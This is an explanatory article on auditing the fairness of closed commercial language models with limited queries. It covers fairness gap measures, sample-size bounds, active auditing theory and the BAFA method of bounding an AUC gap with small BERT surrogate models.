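# Auditing the fairness of a commercial language model with a small surrogate model

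## What does a fairness audit measure, and what can a small surrogate do for it?

A fairness audit tests whether an automated system treats groups of people differently. Suppose a news site pays a company to score its readers' comments for toxicity. An outside auditor wants to know whether comments that mention Black people or Muslims fare worse than comments that mention white people or Christians. Or suppose an employer has a language model read short biographies and estimate how likely each person is to be a professor, and the auditor wants to know whether it does this as well for women as for men. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) used both cases to test BAFA, a method that uses small language models to put bounds on the unfairness of a larger one.

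The model under audit is the *target model*. It is usually commercial and closed, and the auditor has only *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, training data or other internals. Each input the auditor sends is a *query*. Companies charge for queries or cap their number, so the auditor has a limited *query budget*. The queries come from an *audit pool*, a fixed collection of comments or biographies. Each item is marked with a group membership and often a correct label, such as human annotators' judgment that a comment is toxic. The pools in the BAFA experiments held about 50,000 items each.

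A *surrogate model* is a smaller open model that the auditor runs on local machines, so only computing time limits the number of queries. The auditor can run the whole pool of comments through it, change a word in every comment, and run the pool again. The auditor hopes that using the small model will save queries to the large one. How many queries it can save depends on what the audit measures.

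### The parity gap, the false positive gap and the AUC gap

A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups on some chosen measure of the target's behaviour. The simplest measure is the share of positive decisions. "Positive" carries no praise here: for a toxicity scorer, the positive decision is to flag the comment. The *demographic parity gap* is then

P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B).

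*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites. When a language model classified the comments, the gap between those about Christians and those about Muslims was −0.228, meaning that the model flagged comments about Muslims about 23 percentage points more often.

An auditor can compute this gap without knowing which comments are really toxic, so nobody has to label them. But without labels, the gap is hard to interpret. If that collection contained more abuse about Muslims than about Christians, even a perfectly accurate model would show a parity gap.

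The *false positive gap* avoids this problem because it is calculated only from harmless comments. It is the share of harmless comments about group A that the target flags, minus the same share for group B. False positives are the errors that matter to people whose ordinary comments are removed, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) treats a high false positive rate as the sign that a moderation service silences legitimate speech. To measure the gap, someone has to decide beforehand which comments are harmless.

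Both gaps require a yes-or-no decision. Many commercial scorers return a number instead, and each customer chooses the threshold above which comments are removed. The auditor may not know the threshold, and different customers may use different ones. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is useful here because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen negative item gets a lower score than a randomly chosen positive one. A positive item is one whose correct label is "toxic", whatever the target decides about it. An AUC of 1.0 means the model scores every toxic comment above every harmless one, and 0.5 is what random scoring would achieve. The *AUC gap* is the AUC within group A minus the AUC within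 group B.

For example, suppose there are four comments about each group, two toxic and two harmless. In group A, the toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.7 and the harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are four possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, and the toxic comment scores higher in all of them, so the AUC is 1.0. In group B, the toxic comments score 0.8 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.5 and 0.3. The toxic comment scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC gap is 0.25.

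Now add 0.2 to every score in group B. The order within the group stays as it was, so the AUC does too. But suppose that the news site removes every comment that scores strictly above 0.6:

| | Toxic | Harmless | AUC | Comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.2 | 1.0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Group B, before | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
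| Group B, after | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

After the shift, the site takes down one harmless comment about group B and none about group A. The false positive rates were equal before and now differ by 0.5, but the AUC gap has not changed. The parity gap is even more misleading, because it falls from 0.25 to zero now that the site flags two of the four comments about each group.

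The AUC gap misses the shift because it never compares a comment about one group with a comment about the other. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) illustrates the general problem with a bank that lends only to applicants who score above a strict cut-off. Two groups can have the same AUC while the bank approves very different shares of their creditworthy members, because AUC averages over all cut-offs and the bank uses only one.

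Some measures do compare across groups. One that Borkan and colleagues propose is the chance that a toxic comment from the rest of the data outscores a harmless comment about the group in question. With group A as the rest of the data, that chance drops from 1.0 to 0.875 after the shift (a tie counts as half a win). Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, take the chance that a positive from one group outranks a negative from the other and subtract the chance of the reverse. They found disparities in scores for recidivism, income and cardiac arrest that a comparison of within-group accuracy did not reveal. Their measure can also mislead. In the toy example, it falls from 0.25 to zero after the shift.

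The auditor has to choose which gap to measure. The BAFA experiments estimate the AUC gap, which can be small even when the target model scores one group higher across the board. When the auditor knows the threshold in use, the false positive gap at that threshold is more direct evidence of harm.

### What random sampling costs

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages, so an auditor cannot measure it from a single answer by the target. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested what limits an auditor in practice by training neural networks to estimate the parity gaps of small classifiers. The number of queries and the size of the auditor's network mattered more than access to the classifier's internals.

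How many queries does it take, then? The plain method is to draw n comments at random from each group, send them to the target, and subtract one flagged share from the other. To get the gap right within ε, it is enough to get each share right within ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, limits the chance that a share from n comments misses the truth by ε/2 or more to at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). With two groups, the chance that either share misses is at most twice that. Setting 4·exp(−nε²/2) equal to the failure probability δ that the auditor will tolerate, and solving for n, gives

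n = (2/ε²) · ln(4/δ) per group.

For a margin of two percentage points (ε = 0.02) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 5,000 × 4.38, or about 21,900 comments per group and 43,800 in all. Because ε² is in the denominator, halving the margin quadruples the number of comments needed. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, take this kind of sampling as the baseline that a cleverer auditing method has to beat.

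The corresponding bound for the AUC gap in the BAFA paper is (8/ε²)·ln(4/δ), which is four times as large. At the same margin and confidence, it comes to about 87,600 comments per group, more than the entire audit pool of 50,000. This is a reason to be suspicious of the formula, since an auditor who had sent in the whole pool would know the pool's gap exactly.

The suspicion is partly justified, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any target and therefore requires large samples. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that requires fewer samples when a hypothesis test is enough. If the target flags around 10% of comments in each group, the auditor needs about 3,500 comments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms. This is a sixth of the Hoeffding figure,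 but the test can only show that a gap exists, not estimate its size to within two points. The saving also shrinks as the flagged share approaches one half, where the test requires 9,800 comments per group. Measures that rely on correct labels tend to need more data. In the tutorial's income-prediction example, testing for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many samples as testing for a parity gap.

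Even the larger figure covers only one pair of groups, and audits usually compare more. The moderation audit by Hartmann and colleagues covered eight marginalised groups. Comparing each with a common reference group takes nine samples, or about 197,000 queries on the Hoeffding count. OpenAI reports that its moderation model improved on its predecessor across forty languages, and repeating the audit in each would bring the total to 7.9 million queries.

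Whether an auditor can send that many requests depends largely on who the auditor is. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* model is free to use, but its documentation lists a limit of 5,000 requests a day for the lowest tier of users. At one comment per request, the single pair of groups would take nine days and the full programme more than four years. Customers who have spent more with the company have no daily cap. At 500 requests a minute, they could finish the full programme in eleven days, provided the comments were short enough to stay under a separate limit on the volume of text. A well-funded auditor of this service should therefore have little trouble with the limits, but they could hinder a small charity or anyone whose method needs many queries per comment. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial services. One part of their work, which measured how much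 each word contributed to a score, took two weeks of continuous requests to two of the services.

A finished audit also goes out of date. Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, was long a standard tool for researchers, but Jigsaw retrained the model behind it without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A fairness gap measured before such a change is no guide to the gap after it, and the auditor has to repeat the audit. That is impossible if the model has been withdrawn, as Perspective API will be on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition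 Period*.

### Three jobs for a surrogate

A small model could help an auditor by choosing the queries, putting bounds on the gap, or suggesting what to test. Each job requires the small model to resemble the large one in a different way, so a surrogate that is good enough for one job may be useless for another.

*Choosing the queries.* An auditor learns more from some inputs than from others. If every plausible model would flag a given comment, there is little point in paying to check whether the target does. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to pick test inputs for the 70-billion-parameter version. In most settings, this gave a more accurate estimate of the larger model's average error than the same number of random picks. An average error is simpler than a gap between groups, but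 the same principle applies. The surrogate has to rank the candidate inputs roughly by how informative they are, but its scores need not match the target's, a point Hartmann and colleagues also make about query selection in BAFA. If the auditor weights the answers to correct for the uneven selection, as Berrada and colleagues do, a poor ranking wastes queries but does not make the estimate systematically too high or too low.

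*Bounding the gap.* The auditor starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of models that might stand in for the target. Each answer from the target rules some of them out, and the models consistent with every answer so far form the *version space*. If three candidates survive, with parity gaps of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.11, the auditor can report an *uncertainty interval* from 0.05 to 0.11. Further queries will narrow it if they eliminate the candidates at either end. This method relies on the class containing the target, or at least a model that has the same fairness gap and answers the queries as the target does. Yan and Zhang assume that the target is in the class, as it might be if a regulator knew that a lender used a linear classifier. A commercial language model does not belong to any class of small models. If no candidate has the target's gap, the interval can be narrow and still exclude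 the true value, which is worse than wasting a few queries.

*Suggesting bias hypotheses.* A *bias hypothesis* is a testable statement that the target treats a named group worse on a named kind of input. For example, the target might wrongly flag comments that quote an insult in order to rebut it, and do so more often when the insult is about Muslims. Earlier researchers had found that open models make mistakes on such rebuttals, on slurs that a group has reclaimed, and on mere mentions of an identity. The moderation audit by Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services had the same faults. For this use, the surrogate must share the target's weaknesses. It could predict most of the target's scores well and still lack the one bias that matters. If the surrogate has a bias that the target lacks, the auditor wastes only the queries needed to rule it out. A bias that the target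 has and the surrogate lacks is a greater danger, because it is left off the list of hypotheses to test.

When people say that a surrogate "reduces the search space" of an audit, they may mean either of two spaces. The first is the set of models that the target could be. Only answers from the target can shrink this set, and shrinking it tells the auditor something about the target's fairness gap, provided the hypothesis class is adequate. The second is the list of hypotheses to test, which a surrogate can shorten. For example, eight groups, ten kinds of phrasing and forty languages make 3,200 combinations. An auditor could run all of them through a small model and keep the fifty that look worst, which could help a lot if the auditor is limited to 5,000 queries a day. But until the auditor tests those fifty on the target, the results describe only the small model.

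## Why can a few well-chosen queries settle a fairness gap, and when does that reasoning fail?

Suppose a lender scores every applicant from 0 to 1 and accepts those who score above a threshold t. An outside auditor knows that the lender works this way but does not know t. The auditor also knows how the scores are distributed. In group 1, every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In group 0, low scores are more common, with density 2(1 − x) at score x. The lender therefore accepts a share 1 − t of group 1 and (1 − t)² of group 0, and the demographic parity gap is

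(1 − t) − (1 − t)² = t(1 − t).

The auditor only has to find one number, and can do it by binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds with each query. Say the true threshold is 0.5, so the true gap is 0.25. The auditor sends in five applicants, all from group 1:

| Applicant's score | Answer | Threshold is between | Gap is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | reject | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 0.25 |
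| 0.75 | accept | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.188 and 0.25 |
| 0.625 | accept | 0.5 and 0.625 | 0.234 and 0.25 |
| 0.5625 | accept | 0.5 and 0.5625 | 0.246 and 0.25 |
| 0.53125 | accept | 0.5 and 0.53125 | 0.249 and 0.25 |

Five queries locate the gap within an interval 0.001 wide. By the Hoeffding formula, random sampling would need about 37 million applicants per group to guarantee the same margin with 95% confidence. Five queries are enough because the auditor assumes that if the lender accepts one applicant, it accepts everyone with a higher score, in both groups. If the lender accepts someone who scores 0.75, that single answer covers a quarter of group 1 and a sixteenth of group 0. Random sampling makes no such assumption, so each answer covers only one applicant.

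### From a single threshold to any class of models

Yan and Zhang turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. The target is a classifier h* from a hypothesis class H that the auditor knows. The auditor also knows the distribution of inputs, or has as many unlabelled examples as needed, and can therefore compute the parity gap µ(h) of any candidate h. All that is missing is which candidate the target is. H(h*, S) denotes the version space after the auditor has queried a set of inputs S. Its *diameter* is the spread of the gaps that are still possible:

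diam(V) = largest µ(h) in V − smallest µ(h) in V.

Once the diameter is at most 2ε, the auditor can stop and report the midpoint between the smallest and largest gaps, which is within ε of every gap in the version space. The version space contains the target, so the midpoint is within ε of the target's gap.

Estimating the fairness gap to within a set margin is easier than learning the model. Suppose the lender's auditor accepts a margin of error of 0.05. A rejection at a score of 0.185 and an acceptance at 0.815 are then enough. The threshold could still be anywhere between those scores, but every such threshold gives a gap between 0.151 and 0.25, so the auditor can report 0.20 and be within 0.05 of the true gap.

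Which inputs should the auditor send? Yan and Zhang answer with a recursive cost function. Write V[x, y] for the candidates in V that give answer y to input x. Then

Cost(V) = 0 if diam(V) ≤ 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]).

The recursion describes a game between the auditor and an opponent. The auditor picks the input that leaves the fewest queries still to make in the worst case. The opponent then picks the answer that leaves the most, as long as at least one candidate is consistent with all the answers so far. For the lender, with a margin of 0.05, the auditor needs three queries in the worst case. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four ranges of thresholds, and it takes at least five to keep the gap from varying by more than 0.1 within any range.

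The two main theorems apply to a finite class H, such as a fine grid of thresholds. Theorem 3.1 shows that if h* is in H, an auditor who always sends the input that this recursion picks needs at most Cost(H) queries to reach an estimate µ̂ with |µ̂ − µ(h*)| ≤ ε. Theorem 3.2 shows that any deterministic method limited to fewer queries has an error greater than ε for some h* in H. With so few queries, the opponent can always answer so that two candidates remain whose gaps are more than 2ε apart. A deterministic auditor reports the same estimate for both, so the estimate is off by more than ε for at least one of them.

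### How much does the class save?

Yan and Zhang compare the optimal cost with two simpler approaches. Proposition 3.3 relates it to random sampling:

Cost(H) ≤ O((1/ε²) · ln|H|),

where |H| is the number of candidates. A random sample of this size has a good chance of giving an accurate gap for every candidate at once. At least one fixed set of inputs must therefore do so, and a deterministic auditor can use that set.

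Proposition 3.4 relates the cost to *active learning*, in which the auditor queries only inputs on which the surviving candidates disagree, until all of them are close to the target:

Cost(H) ≤ O(θ(ε) · ln|H| · ln(1/ε)).

The factor θ, the *disagreement coefficient*, measures how widely disagreements are scattered. For the candidates that differ from a given model on at most a share r of inputs, we can measure the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. θ is the largest ratio of this second share to r. For thresholds it is only 2, because all the disagreements lie in a narrow band around the threshold. When θ is small, halving ε adds a fixed number of queries to this bound but quadruples the size of a random sample.

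Estimating the parity gap from a reconstructed model can magnify the model's errors. If the model disagrees with the target on a share α of all inputs, its parity gap can differ from the target's by as much as α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. If that group is 10% of the population, a model that matches the target on 99% of inputs could still give a gap that is off by ten percentage points.

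The other problem is how large ln|H| can get. It is about 7 for a grid of a thousand thresholds, but it could be as high as 1.1 billion for networks with 100 million 16-bit parameters, which would make both bounds useless. Plain random sampling doesn't need a hypothesis class, so the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on ln|H|.

This limit applies to any method and is not only a weakness of the proofs. Theorem 4.5 gives a lower bound in terms of the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 1/40, then for any method with a budget below the order of min(d, 1/ε²), there is some target in the class and some distribution of inputs for which the method has more than a one in eight chance of missing by more than ε. At ε = 0.02, 1/ε² is 2,500, so for classes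 with a VC dimension well above 2,500, no method does much better than random sampling in the worst case. A particular target and pool may need fewer queries, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### An algorithm that an auditor can run

The optimal method has a practical problem as well. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H| is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They therefore propose a randomised algorithm that replaces the recursion with repeated model training:

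1. The auditor fits a guess ĥ to the target's answers so far and starts an empty test set T.
2. The auditor trains two models from the class, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. Both must give the same answers as ĥ on T.
3. If their gaps are more than 2ε apart, the auditor adds inputs to T on which one of the two models departs from ĥ, using a randomised weighting to choose them, and goes back to step 2.
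4. Once the gaps are within 2ε, the auditor sends T to the target.
5. If the target agrees with ĥ on all of T, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps. If not, the auditor returns to step 1 with the new answers.

Step 2 is *constrained empirical risk minimisation*, which means training a model to make as few errors as possible while forcing it to get certain examples right. To find the largest gap, the auditor trains a model to accept everyone in group 1 and reject everyone in group 0, while matching the fixed answers on T. To find the smallest gap, the auditor swaps the labels. Only step 4 uses the query budget.

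With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of queries is at most of the order

Cost(H) · M · log(|H|M/δ) · log|X|,

where M is the largest number of wrong guesses that the learner in step 1 can make and |X| is the number of possible inputs. A learner that always follows the majority of the surviving candidates makes at most log₂|H| wrong guesses.

Yan and Zhang tried the algorithm on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, and on Student Performance, a set of school exam results. At every budget they tested, from 20 to 120 queries, it left a smaller diameter than either random sampling or active learning. The estimate's average error was usually lower with one of the two active methods than with random sampling, but which method did better varied with the budget. In both tests the target was a logistic regression, a simple linear model of the kind the auditor was assuming,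 so the experiments did not test what happens when that assumption is false.

### Swapping the model after the audit

A small diameter also protects against a particular trick. A company could pass an audit and then replace its model. It would have to keep giving the same answers to the auditor's old queries, since the auditor could send them again and notice a change. But any other model in the version space meets that condition. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate holds for all of them:

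|µ(h) − µ̂| ≤ ε for every h in H(h*, S).

An auditor who waits until the diameter is at most 2ε and reports the midpoint automatically has this guarantee, but one who samples at random may not. In Yan and Zhang's example, group 1 consists of 2n applicants, with n = 1/ε², and the class *shatters* them, which means that every pattern of acceptances and rejections comes from some model in the class. All models reject everyone in group 0, so the gap is the share of group 1 that the company accepts. A random sample of n applicants gives a good estimate of this share, but the company can then switch to a model that treats the n untested applicants in any way it likes.

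With ε = 0.02, there are 5,000 applicants and the auditor tests 2,500. If the company accepts 750 of those, the auditor reports a gap of about 0.30. The company could then raise the gap to 0.65 by accepting all the untested applicants, or lower it to 0.15 by rejecting them all. Choosing a different 2,500 to test would not help, because the class shatters the whole group. In a similar example with a margin of 0.25, a fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the present gap for a group of any size, but a manipulation-proof audit needs a number of queries proportional to the group's size.

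The protection holds only if the replacement comes from H and the company answers honestly during the audit. Detecting dishonest answers is a separate problem, discussed later in the section on what an auditor would gain from more access.

### When the target is not in the class

Now suppose the lender has a second rule, unknown to the auditor, that also rejects group 0 applicants who score between 0.6 and 0.8. These applicants make up 12% of group 0, so the lender accepts 13% of that group instead of 25%, and the gap rises from 0.25 to 0.37. The auditor's five applicants all came from group 1, so their answers stay the same and the auditor still reports a gap between 0.249 and 0.25.

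Sending group 0 applicants instead doesn't fix this. A binary search would get rejections at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.78125 and acceptances at 0.875 and 0.8125. These answers are consistent with a single threshold near 0.8, so the auditor would report a gap between 0.15 and 0.17, which is even further from the truth.

Querying one applicant from each group, both with a score of 0.7, would expose the hidden rule. The lender accepts one and rejects the other, so no threshold fits both answers and the version space is empty, which tells the auditor that the assumption was wrong. But after the original five queries, every surviving candidate accepts both of these applicants, so a method that only queries inputs on which the candidates disagree would not query either. It never tests the predictions that all the candidates share, which is where a mistake in the choice of class would show up. Random sampling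 is slower but also tests inputs on which the candidates agree. With about 3,500 applicants per group, the estimated gap would be within 0.05 of 0.37 with 95% confidence, which rules out 0.25.

Theorem 3.1 applies only if h* is in H. When the target is a large language model, a family of small models may not contain h*, and a narrow interval is not evidence that it does.

Using a larger class doesn't fix the error here, because the larger class doesn't contain the hidden rule either. If the auditor allows a separate threshold for each group and runs both binary searches, for ten queries in all, the interval becomes 0.42 to 0.46. The true gap of 0.37 is now below the interval instead of above it.

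At the far extreme, the auditor could admit every possible function from inputs to answers. The target is then certainly in the class, but an answer about one input reveals nothing about any other. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, work out the diameter that remains:

diam = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 0 queried).

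Querying a tenth of each group leaves a diameter of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Only the number of queries from each group matters, so no selection method protects better against a later swap than random sampling. The same is true for an auditor who knows nothing about the company's model class. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any answers on the audit set and still predict well elsewhere, as large models often can.

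They also trained linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees with 500 different settings on three tabular datasets, and measured the diameter left by random audits of 10% of the inputs. The diameter was larger for more flexible models, and came close to 2 on two of the datasets. For models tuned only for accuracy, it was small on the two larger datasets. But a company that wanted to be hard to audit could usually pick a more flexible setting and lose less than 1% in accuracy.

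If the auditor's hypothesis class is too small, it may not contain the target and the interval may be wrong, but if the class is large enough to be safe, the interval may hardly shrink. Thresholds are a good example of a small class because a lender might actually use one. For a commercial language model, nobody knows of a small class that contains the model.

### Later theory

Several researchers have since tried to audit models without assuming they belong to a known class. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses the fact that any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of simple building blocks, one for each subset of the features. The weights are the function's *Fourier coefficients*. The auditor doesn't need all of them, since the parity gap depends only on the constant term and on subsets that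 include the protected attribute. To find the large coefficients, the auditor starts with all the subsets in one group, splits it by whether a subset contains a given feature, uses queries to estimate the total weight in each half, and discards any half with little weight. Repeating this for each feature in turn leaves a short list of subsets with large coefficients.

This works for any target with suitable features, but in theory it no longer reduces the number of queries needed to measure the parity gap. The auditor needs on the order of (1/ε²)·log(4/δ) queries, the same as for random sampling. Two other properties need fewer, on the order of 1/ε. These are robustness, which is how often small random changes to an input flip the answer, and individual fairness, which is whether similar people get the same answer.

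In experiments on three datasets and three types of model, Ajarra and colleagues report that their method estimated the parity gap with lower error than random sampling in all nine combinations. They could run Yan and Zhang's approach in only one of the nine, logistic regression on COMPAS. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same pair of errors, 0.006 against 0.077, appears for three different combinations, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The method also suits tables better than text, because a reader's comment is not a short list of yes-or-no features. Hartmann and colleagues classify this approach as one for discretised inputs.

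Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object to manipulation-proofness itself. They argue that holding a company to its old answers on a large audit set practically prevents it from changing the model, even for a harmless update. In their method, the company tells the auditor which class of models it may move to, and the auditor looks for models in that class with the same parity gap as the present one. The present model can lie outside the class, and if no model in the class has the same gap, the auditor uses the closest. The number of samples grows with 1/ε² and with the *SP dimension*, which is related to the VC dimension but counts only patterns of answers that treat the groups differently. If the VC dimension is infinite, the audit is impossible. With 1,000 samples from a logistic regression, and neural networks or random forests as the possible replacements,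 the estimates were off by about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on Student Performance. This method drops the assumption about the target, but it again needs at least as many samples as random sampling.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), a second paper by the same pair, also assumes a known class. The auditor sends one person from each group at a time and receives only the differences between the answers, with the aim of auditing the largest parity gap between any two of several groups. The number of queries depends on how many of these cross-group combinations the class can single out one by one, which addresses a question that Yan and Zhang had left open for two groups. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with 1/ε, not 1/ε². Cross-group pairs would have exposed the lender's hidden rule. But if the class contains only single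 thresholds, every candidate predicts no difference between two applicants who both score 0.7, so the auditor would still have no reason to try them.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests whether a gap is within a regulator's tolerance, which is a less demanding goal than estimating the gap. The auditor goes through a fixed pool one item at a time and aims to reach a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible. The test uses the target model's decisions, plus its scores if the company provides them, and doesn't need its parameters.

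Most of this work concerns the parity gap. Yan and Zhang left measures that depend on correct labels as an open problem, but the false positive gap is easy to add when the audit pool already has labels, because it is the parity gap among harmless comments. The AUC gap is harder to handle because it depends on rankings rather than yes-or-no decisions. BAFA bounds it with a class of small BERT models that only have to match the target's scores approximately.

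## How can a small language model put bounds on a large model's fairness gap?

In BAFA, which Hartmann and colleagues released in January 2026, the auditor trains two BERT models in every round. BERT is an open language model that Google released in 2018, and its base version has about 110 million parameters, few enough to train on a single graphics card. The auditor trains one model to make the AUC gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible, while both must reproduce the scores that the target has given so far. Their two gaps are the ends of the uncertainty interval. The auditor next queries the target with the texts on which the two models' scores differ most.

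### Training the two extreme surrogates

The auditor starts with a *seed set*, a small sample stratified by group and label. Hartmann and colleagues used four texts, which is enough for one toxic and one harmless comment about each of two groups. The target scores them between 0 and 1. From then on, a surrogate h belongs to the version space if it comes within a tolerance λ of every score s that the auditor has seen:

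|h(xᵢ) − sᵢ| ≤ λ for every queried text xᵢ.

The experiments used λ = 0.01. If the target scored a comment 0.62, every surviving surrogate has to score it between 0.61 and 0.63.

The auditor can compute µ(h), the AUC gap of surrogate h on the audit pool, without any queries. The auditor then finds the h in the version space with the largest µ(h) and the one with the smallest. Both searches use the constrained training from Yan and Zhang's algorithm, with scores in place of yes-or-no answers.

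Anyone reimplementing this method needs to include unqueried texts when computing the fairness gap µ(h). Hartmann and colleagues describe the training batches as queried texts, which are enough for the constraints. But both surrogates are within 0.01 of the target on those texts, so their gaps could hardly differ if µ(h) were computed on them alone.

**The sigmoid.** A neural network learns by small changes to its weights, each in the direction that improves the objective. AUC offers no such direction. It counts the pairs in which the toxic text outscores the harmless one, and a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order. BAFA therefore replaces the count for each pair, which is 1 or 0, with

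σ((h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x⁺ is a toxic text, x⁻ is a harmless text from the same group, and τ is a constant that sets how sharp the comparison is. With τ = 0.1, a pair counts as 0.73 if the toxic text scores 0.1 above the harmless one and as 0.27 if it scores 0.1 below, so any change in the score difference now changes the objective. Averaging over all pairs in each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a smooth version of the AUC gap. The smooth version is only for training, and the auditor reports ordinary AUC.

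**The multipliers.** Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, describe the open-source library that BAFA uses to enforce the constraints. Each constraint has a *Lagrange multiplier* mᵢ, a price that the surrogate pays for missing the target's score. With one multiplier per queried text, training for the largest gap means adjusting the surrogate's weights to minimise

−(smooth AUC gap) + Σ mᵢ · (|h(xᵢ) − sᵢ| − λ).

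For the smallest gap, the first minus sign goes. The multipliers change as training proceeds:

mᵢ ← max(0, mᵢ + η · (|h(xᵢ) − sᵢ| − λ)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the target scored a comment 0.62 and the surrogate scores it 0.70. The surrogate is 0.07 beyond the tolerance, so the multiplier rises by 0.07η and the next change to the weights puts more effort into that comment. When the surrogate is comfortably within the tolerance, the multiplier falls and training goes back to stretching the gap.

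A single fixed penalty for all mismatches can miss the right answer, although it would be simpler. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example, which is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit smaller than 1. With a penalty weight below 1, the best x is π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, it is 0, which puts sin x much further below the limit than necessary. No weight gives the right answer, where sin x is exactly at the limit. In an audit, a penalty that is too weak would let the surrogate widen its gap by contradicting the target's answers. Tuning the penalty also takes a lot of computation. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding a good penalty for a single network took seven training runs, and a full BAFA audit trains about 150 surrogates.

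### The interval and the stopping rule

As in Yan and Zhang's method, the auditor reports the midpoint of the interval, here µ_min to µ_max, and stops once half the interval's width is at most ε. In their experiments, Hartmann and colleagues turned off this stopping rule and ran each audit for 75 rounds of 16 queries, a total of 1,204 with the seed set. They compared the estimates with the true gap, which they knew. In practice, an auditor doesn't know the true gap and can judge the estimate only by the interval's width.

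### Choosing the next sixteen texts

If the interval is still too wide, the auditor draws 1,000 candidates from the texts that the target has not yet scored, runs both surrogates on them, and computes the disagreement

d(x) = |h_max(x) − h_min(x)|.

Sending the texts with the largest d(x) could fill the audit with one kind of text, such as toxic comments about one group. BAFA therefore multiplies d(x) by a weight that depends on the text's group and label:

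w = 1 + α · (r − 1), where r = share of the pool ÷ share of the queries so far.

A cap on r keeps a very rare combination from dominating the queries. The final settings used α = 2, which gives a negative weight to any combination with more than twice its proper share of the queries. The comments with the least disagreement would then rank highest within that combination, so an implementation should set the minimum weight to zero.

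This toy round uses invented scores. The pool has equal numbers of comments from each of the four combinations of group and label. Of the 20 comments queried so far, eight were toxic comments about group A and four came from each of the other three combinations. To keep the arithmetic short, the gap depends only on the four remaining candidates.

| Candidate | Score from h_max | Score from h_min | Disagreement | Weight | Priority |
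|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, toxic | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Group A, harmless | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Group B, toxic | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Group B, harmless | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Both surrogates rank the two group A comments correctly, so both have an AUC of 1 there. In group B, h_max scores the harmless comment above the toxic one, so its AUC is 0, while h_min ranks them correctly and has an AUC of 1. The AUC gap is therefore 1 for h_max and 0 for h_min, and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

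The toxic comment about group B has the highest priority, so the auditor sends it to the target, which scores it 0.72. All surrogates must now score it between 0.71 and 0.73, which excludes h_max because it scored the comment 0.45. The upper end of the interval may not fall, though, because the next h_max could keep the gap at 1 by scoring the harmless comment above 0.73. If the target's answers about similar comments rule out such a score, the interval closes.

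Without the weights, the auditor would have sent the toxic comment about group A, because the surrogates disagree most about its score. But they agree on the order of the group A comments, so that disagreement does not widen the interval. Hartmann and colleagues describe their rule as based on disagreement about the ranking of pairs, but their pseudocode uses the plain difference in scores, as this example does. Counting only the pairs whose order changes would be closer to the stated aim but would take more computation.

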